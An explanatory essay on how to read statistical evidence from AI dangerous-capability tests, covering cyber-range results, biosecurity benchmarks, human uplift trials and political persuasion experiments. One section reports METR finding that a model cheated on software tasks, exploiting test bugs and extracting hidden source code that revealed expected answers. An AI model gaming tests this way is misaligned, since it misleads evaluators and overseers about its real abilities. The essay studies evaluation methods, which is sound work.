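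SecureBio's virology result seems a better candidate for ruling a capability in, because the model beat every expert who took the test, and the questions cover tacit knowledge that people normally acquire in the laboratory. The result is good evidence that the model knows a great deal of practical virology, but weaker evidence that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Testing that requires a trial with human participants.

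### Once or reliably

For some dangerous abilities, a single success shows that a model has them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

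Even one genuine success in the ten attempts would show that Mythos Preview can complete the attack, regardless of the sample size or p-value. Its success rate is much less certain, with a 95 per cent lower limit of about 9 per cent and an upper limit of about 61 per cent.

| Claim | Severity after 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|
| can complete the attack at all | 1 |
| succeeds more than 5% of the time | 0.99 |
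| succeeds more than 10% of the time | 0.93 |
| succeeds more than 30% of the time | 0.38 |
| succeeds more than half the time | 0.05 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of the model a month later and that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed rate had doubled, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress than the change from 3 to 6 because no model had completed that network before.

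How reassuring a low success rate is depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Someone who can try 25 times, with an independent 9 per cent chance of success each time, has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, the defenders might notice the first few attempts and block the rest.

AISI's simulation had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. A model that was helpless against a well-defended company could therefore have done just as well. AISI sensibly concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network, and it plans to use defended networks in future tests. The model's failures don't show the limit of its ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the computation limit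 AISI had set.

### Tests that are too small

Many safety tests are not sensitive enough, rather than too sensitive. Kaur examined eight published sets of prompts, most of which measure how often a model produces harmful output. That rate differs from a capability score, but sample size affects the sensitivity of both measurements in the same way.

Suppose one model gives a harmful response to 1 per cent of prompts and an improved version halves that rate. Kaur calculates that, across eight prompt sets, the power to detect the improvement ranges from 14.9 per cent with 250 prompts to 59.3 per cent with 2,100. Each model would have to answer about 3,680 prompts for the comparison to reach 80 per cent power. The 1 per cent rate is an assumption, because companies have published few estimates of the real rates. The figures are good evidence that small comparisons are unreliable, but they are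 a poor basis for ranking the sets, which measure different things. One set, for example, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

Kaur also shows that a set with too few prompts to compare two models can still be used to put an upper limit on one model's rate of harm. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the 95 per cent upper limit is 0.57 per cent. This is low enough if any rate below 1 per cent is acceptable, but not for a catastrophic response that would matter even if it occurred once in 10,000 prompts, because a model with that rate would produce no harmful output on 520 prompts 95 per cent of the time.

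Some biological tests are smaller still. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model answers with probabilities, but suppose a test had 21 right-or-wrong questions and a threshold of 60 per cent. A model would need 17 correct answers to score significantly above the threshold at the 0.05 level. If its true score were 75 per cent, it would get that many only 37 per cent of the time.

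A significant result from a test this small would indicate a score well above the threshold, provided that the company would also have reported a non-significant one. Readers could learn almost nothing from a non-significant result. Missed dangers are therefore a more serious worry here than significant results from scores only trivially above the threshold, which are more likely with long tests, pooled collections of tests and scores averaged over many runs.

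### When the scoring rule decides

Sampling error can be a minor part of the uncertainty. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

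METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
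|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the first interval is about 3.5 times the estimate, and the bottom is less than half of it. Changing the scoring rule from failure to success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. If a company had set a threshold of 50 hours, the model would be clearly below it under the first rule and far above it under the last. More tasks would narrow the intervals, but they could easily increase confidence in both results without bringing them closer together.

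The right rule depends on the claim. An exploit should count as a failure if the claim is that the model can do long software projects as instructed. If the claim is that it can find and use weaknesses in computer systems, the same exploit is evidence of that ability, though the tasks were not designed to measure it. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

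The biological tests show smaller effects of the same kind. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. The two models differ mainly in which questions they will answer. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the biological knowledge questions and scored 63.3 per cent, while GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent. The change in refusals therefore moved the score by 15 points with the same knowledge in the weights. Even with only 500 questions, the standard error of each score would be about 2 points.

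OpenAI corrected a biology score in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6. The score fell from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because the model had been able to search the web during the original test, while the models it was compared with had not. If the threshold had been 60 per cent, this correction alone would have moved the score from above it to below it.

Jo and Wilson describe an observed score as the sum of ability, random error and systematic shifts. These shifts can come from question wording, the model's settings and the surrounding instructions. A shift that affects every question in the same way acts like the trainees' familiarity with the exam format, so a large test can give a highly significant result that comes entirely from the model's settings.

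### Acting before the evidence is strong

A company may have good reason to strengthen its safeguards even if it has only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost 20 times as much as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when

$$20p > 1 - p$$

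which means when $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Kaur uses the same rule to work out how much evidence a clean test has to provide before a company releases a model.

This is a strong reply to the objection that a positive result on an easy test proves little. The company needs to know whether the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5 per cent, which doesn't require proof that it is. The severity of a test doesn't give that probability. In the earlier example, 95 per cent of models with the capability pass the easy test, as do half of those without it.

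| Probability of the capability before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |

After a pass, the claim that the model has the capability has a severity of 0.5 in every row, but the company should add safeguards only in the second and third rows. In the second row, adding them should already have been the company's plan before the test, and only a fail would change that plan. In the third row, the company should add them even after a fail.

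The first column is the hardest to fill in because a new model is not a random draw from a pool with a known share of dangerous models. The company has the same problem as the admissions officer deciding whether to judge Isaac by his town. It can look at how earlier models did and how much the new one has improved, but its estimate will still be partly a guess. The 20 to 1 ratio is also a guess. Unnecessary safeguards can stop biologists from getting answers to legitimate questions, and if a company treats every model as dangerous, readers can't tell which ones are.

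Stelling and colleagues recommend building a safety margin into the thresholds in case dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly. A company that does this sets its score threshold below the level it believes to be dangerous. A score above the threshold is then an early warning, not evidence that the model is already dangerous.

### "Cannot rule out", "treated as" and "meets"

The wording of an announcement often shows which kind of claim a company is making. "Cannot rule out" means that the company looked for strong evidence that the capability was absent and didn't find it. For example, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to need ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. The phrase can describe a model that came close to the threshold or one that the company tested badly,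 since a test with only 21 questions, for example, can rule out very little.

"Treated as High" describes a decision by OpenAI. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, also as a precaution. Both decisions can be right under the 5 per cent rule even if neither model had the capability. They therefore don't prove that the models could cause severe harm, and OpenAI didn't claim that they did.

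"Meets the threshold" is a claim about the model, and needs evidence that a model without the capability would probably have done worse. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it announced that the model had reached it. For the next version, thezvi quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, "meet the Critical threshold" for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

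These claims are stronger than the precautionary ones, but readers still need the details of the tests to judge them. For biology, the GPT-Rosalind-6 results from a few weeks earlier show how much can depend on a detail such as how refusals are treated. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

Companies can also change the capability threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic reworded its thresholds in August 2026, and that the one for novel biological weapons now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. The blogger calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out other routes to a weapon. If a company changes the definition between two models, the second may be rated "not reached" for an ability that would have reached the threshold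 under the old wording.

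## Positive results from uplift and persuasion trials

A score measures what a model can do by itself. To find out how much the model helps people, researchers run a randomised trial. They give some participants the model and others ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the groups' results. If 10 per cent of the control group complete a task and 25 per cent of the model group do, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5.

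The usual null hypothesis is no uplift, meaning a ratio of 1. But a ratio of 1.1 would worry few people, so a company may set its level of concern at a larger multiple, such as 5. This level is a smallest effect of interest. A trial can reject the null hypothesis easily and still be good evidence that the uplift is below that level.

### A significant uplift of 2.5

Suppose there were 100 people in each group, so 10 succeeded without the model and 25 with it. Statisticians usually analyse ratios through their natural logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from zero. The standard error of the log ratio is

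$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.10}{10} + \frac{1-0.25}{25}} \approx 0.35$$

The logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, which is 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the p-value is about 0.004. The severity of the claim that the uplift is above $m$ is

$$\text{SEV}(U > m) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2.5 - \ln m}{0.35}\right)$$

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| uplift above 1 | 0.996 |
| uplift above 1.4 | 0.95 |
| uplift above 2 | 0.74 |
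| uplift above 2.5 | 0.50 |
| uplift above 5 | 0.02 |

The trial is excellent evidence that the model helps and good evidence that the uplift is no more than 5. It doesn't settle whether the model doubles people's chances. If the company reported only a "significant uplift", readers could conclude that the model had crossed the company's level of concern, even though the data are evidence against that. With 10,000 people in each group, even an uplift of about 1.09 would be significant.

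### Plans for a biological weapon

Few companies have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

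Anthropic measured uplift as the average score of the group using a model divided by that of the control group. It judged that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that one of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic reports uplifts of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

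It gives no intervals for these ratios. The average scores have margins of plus or minus 11 to 13 points, but Anthropic doesn't explain there what the margins measure. They could be standard deviations or 95 per cent intervals for the averages. They are unlikely to be standard errors, because a standard error of 13 points in a group of nine implies a standard deviation of 39 points, and with an average of 25 per cent nearly everyone would have to score close to 0 or 100. Assuming nine people per group, the severities are roughly as follows.

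| Claim | If the margins are standard deviations | If they are 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: uplift above 1 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Opus 4: uplift above 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Opus 4: uplift at most 2.8 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Sonnet 4: uplift at most 2.8 | >0.99 | 0.95 |

On either reading, Opus 4 clearly helped people write better plans. Its estimated uplift was below the lower level of 2.8, but the evidence that the true uplift was below 2.8 is weak, so Anthropic was right to decide that the result was too close to rule out needing stronger safeguards. Treating Sonnet 4 as below 2.8 was also reasonable, although Anthropic had tested an earlier and probably weaker version of it.

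The trial could not have reached the upper level, an uplift of 5, with any sample size. If the control group scores 25 per cent, a group of people who all wrote perfect plans would score only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative upper level, a difference of 80 percentage points, was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 75. A result below either upper level was therefore no reassurance, and only the lower level, which corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, could distinguish between models.

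The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If the controls had averaged 20 per cent instead of 25, the same score for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of 3.15. With nine people and a standard deviation of 13 points, chance shifts of five points are common.

### Better protocols with too many mistakes

By April 2026 Anthropic was using a harder task and a different kind of benchmark. It asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 such mistakes.

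The twelve people who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. Their protocols still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best one had two. Protocols by the ten people who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

The result is significant against "no uplift", but there is also strong evidence that the benchmark wasn't met. At least ten of the twelve protocols had four or more critical failures. If the long-run average were 1.8 failures per protocol or lower, at most 45 per cent of protocols could have four or more, since 45 per cent of 4 is already 1.8. The chance of seeing ten or more such protocols out of twelve would then be less than 1 per cent. The claim that the average is above 1.8 therefore has a severity of at least 0.99, whatever the shape of the distribution.

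The sample was too small to cause the large-sample problem, but readers who knew only that the model gave a significant improvement would still have missed the more important result.

In September 2026, Anthropic described its thresholds for Claude Mythos 5.1 in words instead of multiples. One exercise tested whether generalist biologists with the model could match specialists at protecting a crop from an engineered fungus. Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift over ordinary tools. Two teams included specialists and three didn't, and the graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. This is weak evidence that the groups were equally good, because there are only ten ways to choose two teams out of five. Even if the teams with specialists had ranked first and second, the p-value would have been 0.1.

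Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. Opinions like these are a poor substitute for a control group, as a much larger trial illustrates. The review group MCNAIR has encouraged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic protocols. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but even those without the model did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help.

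*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Participants received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

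The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with the models managed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The upper end of that interval would mean a rise from about one novice in 15 to one in six. The claim that the uplift is at most 2 has a severity of about 0.94, so the trial narrowly fails to exclude a doubling at the 95 per cent level. It does exclude an uplift of 5 for these models, people and tasks. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and with so few successes the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds.

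After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. It gives an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of some uplift is 85.5 per cent, and the interval implies a probability of about 13 per cent that the uplift exceeds 2. This pooled analysis is more precise than the main one, but it offers less reassurance that the uplift is below 2 because its estimate is higher.

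The researchers also found that at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages they tracked, more people reached the stage with the models than without them. If the stages were independent and the models useless, a count of 21 or more would occur about five times in a million. But the stages are far from independent, since someone who never starts a task also misses its later stages. When the researchers accounted for the order of the stages, they estimated the probability of a benefit at 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

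They conclude that the models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. This conclusion is fair if "substantially" means at least threefold, but too strong if it means twofold. The trial also can't rule out much larger uplift from the models of late 2026 or for people who are better at using them.

Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models had helped less, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

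The two kinds of trial don't necessarily contradict each other. Opus 4, which was also one of the models in the laboratory, multiplied the scores for written plans by 2.5, and that figure lies just inside both of the laboratory intervals. The results more likely differ because the trials measured different things. A significant uplift in written plans doesn't severely test the claim that a model helps in a laboratory, because a model that gave only good written advice would probably raise those scores too.

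### Half a point of persuasion

Trials of political persuasion can run online, so they are often hundreds of times larger. Suppose 20,000 people discuss an issue with a model and another 20,000 don't, and everyone then rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{20{,}000}} = 0.25$$

If the first group's average is half a point closer to the model's position, the difference is 2 standard errors and therefore significant. The 95 per cent lower limit is $0.5 - 1.645 \times 0.25$, or 0.09 points. The claim that the model moves people by more than 1 point has a severity of 0.02.

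Most effects in the largest published experiments are much bigger than this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues. In the third experiment, conversations with the leading models of the time moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with no persuasive conversation. For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers contacted participants again a month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

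With the same samples, much smaller differences were also significant. The next table gives some of the researchers' comparisons between versions of a model or ways of using it.

| Comparison | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 against a written message from it | 3.60 | <0.001 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o against the August 2024 version | 3.50 | <0.001 |
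| Choosing replies with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | <0.001 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence against a basic prompt | 2.29 | <0.001 |
| Choosing replies in the same way (leading models, third experiment) | 0.80 | <0.001 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.43 | <0.001 |

The last p-value follows from the interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points. Every difference in the table is significant, although the largest is more than eight times the smallest.

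The result on personalisation best shows the value of a large sample, because a trial of 200 people could not have shown that the effect exists or that it is small. Many people fear that models will persuade by adapting their arguments to what they know about each person. The estimated effect of doing so is about 4 standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. But the claim that it is above half a point has a severity of only 0.26, and the claim that it is at most 1 point has a severity above 0.999. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly describe the gain as small beside the effects of a model's size and training.

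The choice of comparison also matters, and "no conversation" is a weak one because a campaign that doesn't use a model will use something else. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for often lacking a direct comparison with real campaign advertisements, and adds one. A model could easily persuade more people than no conversation would and still be no better than a television advertisement, in which case it would provide no uplift over the campaign's existing tools.

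### When a small average matters

A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a trial finds that conversations with a model change the vote of 0.5 per cent of participants, with a standard error of 0.25 points. If a campaign reaches 4 million people, the estimate implies 20,000 changed votes, enough to decide a close election. But the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is only about 3,600. Reaching more people increases both numbers in proportion, so the relative uncertainty stays the same.

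The calculation also multiplies any bias. If some participants say they have changed their minds only because they think the researchers want to hear it, the campaign will get fewer votes than the calculation predicts. Participants in a paid study are also more likely than members of the public to keep talking to the model, and a rival campaign might use a similar model to persuade voters the other way. A claim about an election therefore needs evidence on each of these points as well as a statistically significant average effect.

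An average effect can also be small because the model has a large effect on only a few people. A shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved by half a point, or that one person in a hundred moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. The two cases give the same average and the same p-value for the difference. Only the second would raise the standard deviation of the ratings, from 25 to about 25.5 points. With 20,000 people in each group, and ratings close to a Normal distribution, a test comparing the two groups' standard deviations would detect this increase about 80 per cent of the time.

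Biological risk is mostly concentrated in this way, because one capable person could do enormous harm. Suppose one novice in a hundred could complete a dangerous project with a model's help, and none could without it. A group of 77 would have a 46 per cent chance of containing no such person. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that benefited more, such as people with more biology experience, and found none. But they could check only the cell task, where enough people succeeded, and comparing subgroups takes far more data than estimating an overall average.

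*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose their subgroups in advance and to expect to need about four times the sample to test whether an effect differs between them. It also recommends setting a threshold for practical importance before the analysis and judging an effect by the scale of use, the costs and the stakes of the task.

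An uplift ratio has to be read alongside the baseline rate. A fivefold uplift on a one-in-a-million chance of success adds four chances in a million, while a 1.4-fold uplift on a 10 per cent chance adds 4 percentage points. Which is worse depends on how many people try and how much harm each success would cause, so a level of concern stated only as a multiple is incomplete.

### Lenient or strict

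Researchers disagree about how much evidence a trial should require. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They recommend designing trials to detect the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern (5, in their example), with at least 95 per cent power at a significance level of 0.05. They also recommend correcting leniently for multiple tests, reporting corrected and uncorrected p-values side by side, and running an equivalence test whenever a result isn't significant.

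On a natural log scale, 5 is 1.61 above 1, so this plan allows a standard error of about 0.45. Any estimate above about 2.4 is significant.

| True uplift | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.95 |

The plan is good at ruling out an uplift above 5, because after any non-significant result the claim "at most 5" has a severity of at least 0.95. A significant result is much less informative. If the estimate is 2.4, the claim "above 5" has a severity of only 0.05, so the positive result would be strong evidence against the uplift the trial was designed to find.

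A trial planned to detect a fivefold uplift would also fail to detect a true uplift of 2.8-fold, the most that Anthropic considered acceptable for written plans, about a third of the time. The laboratory trial roughly met this standard, because with 77 people in a group it had about 95 per cent power to detect a rise from 6.6 to 33 per cent. Its researchers still call it underpowered, and they are right if a doubling matters. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent with the same power would take about 550 people in each group.

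Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that when nobody in the control group succeeds, making the ratio infinite, this is a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. This could cause many false alarms. Suppose that groups of ten attempt a task at which 6.6 per cent of people succeed, with or without the model. In about a quarter of such trials, someone in the model group will succeed and nobody in the control group will, so a useless model will appear to have infinite uplift. Treating an infinite ratio as a sign of a new ability makes sense only if there is other evidence that people can't do the task unaided.

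*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level, 0.005, for new claims that AI has caused some effect, because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and false positives would set bad precedents. It also recommends graded labels, from "suggestive" to "very strong", over a simple verdict of significant or not.

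If researchers applied that level to a trial with 95 per cent power at 0.05, the power would fall to 79 per cent, and they would miss a dangerous uplift about four times as often. They could restore the power by recruiting about 50 per cent more people, which is easy for an online survey but expensive for an eight-week laboratory trial.

The two proposals lead to different readings of the cell task result in the laboratory trial. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded with the models and 62.5 per cent without them (p = 0.025). Under the lenient proposal this result is a warning to follow up, while under the strict one it is at most suggestive. The second description seems better because the researchers tested several tasks and the result for all participants had a p-value of 0.059.

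The guidelines allow a less strict significance level for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. Good and Lehmann proposed the opposite, that the level should fall as the sample grows. In the invented persuasion trial, the smallest significant difference is 0.49 points at a level of 0.05 and 0.70 points at 0.005, and neither figure shows whether a shift of that size matters. The exception does little harm if researchers follow the rest of the guidelines, which require them to report effect sizes and intervals.

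Both proposals set a significance threshold for rejecting "no uplift". The lenient threshold suits a decision about safeguards, where missing a real uplift could be catastrophic, and the strict one suits a published claim that AI has some effect. For either purpose, a reader also needs to know how the uplift compares with the level of concern. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to show that uplift is below 2.8 times when it is really 1.5 times, assuming 95 per cent power and a 10 per cent success rate in the control group. Anthropic's groups had about ten people each, though a graded plan score gives more information about each person than a record of success or failure.

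### Reporting a positive trial

The guidelines include a template for reporting a result. It names the people and the task, the kind of access to AI, the estimated effect with its interval, the comparison group and the period of the study, and it warns that wider claims need more evidence. It would be better still if it also included the level of concern and the claims that the data do and don't support. For the invented trial with an uplift of 2.5, a report could read:

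> Among 200 science students with no laboratory training, 25 per cent of those assigned to use the model completed the task within eight weeks, compared with 10 per cent of those assigned to internet search alone. This is an uplift of 2.5 times (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 4.9). The result is good evidence that the uplift is above 1.4 and below 5, where 5 is the level of concern we set before the trial. It does not settle whether the model doubles success, and we did not test trained biologists or other tasks.
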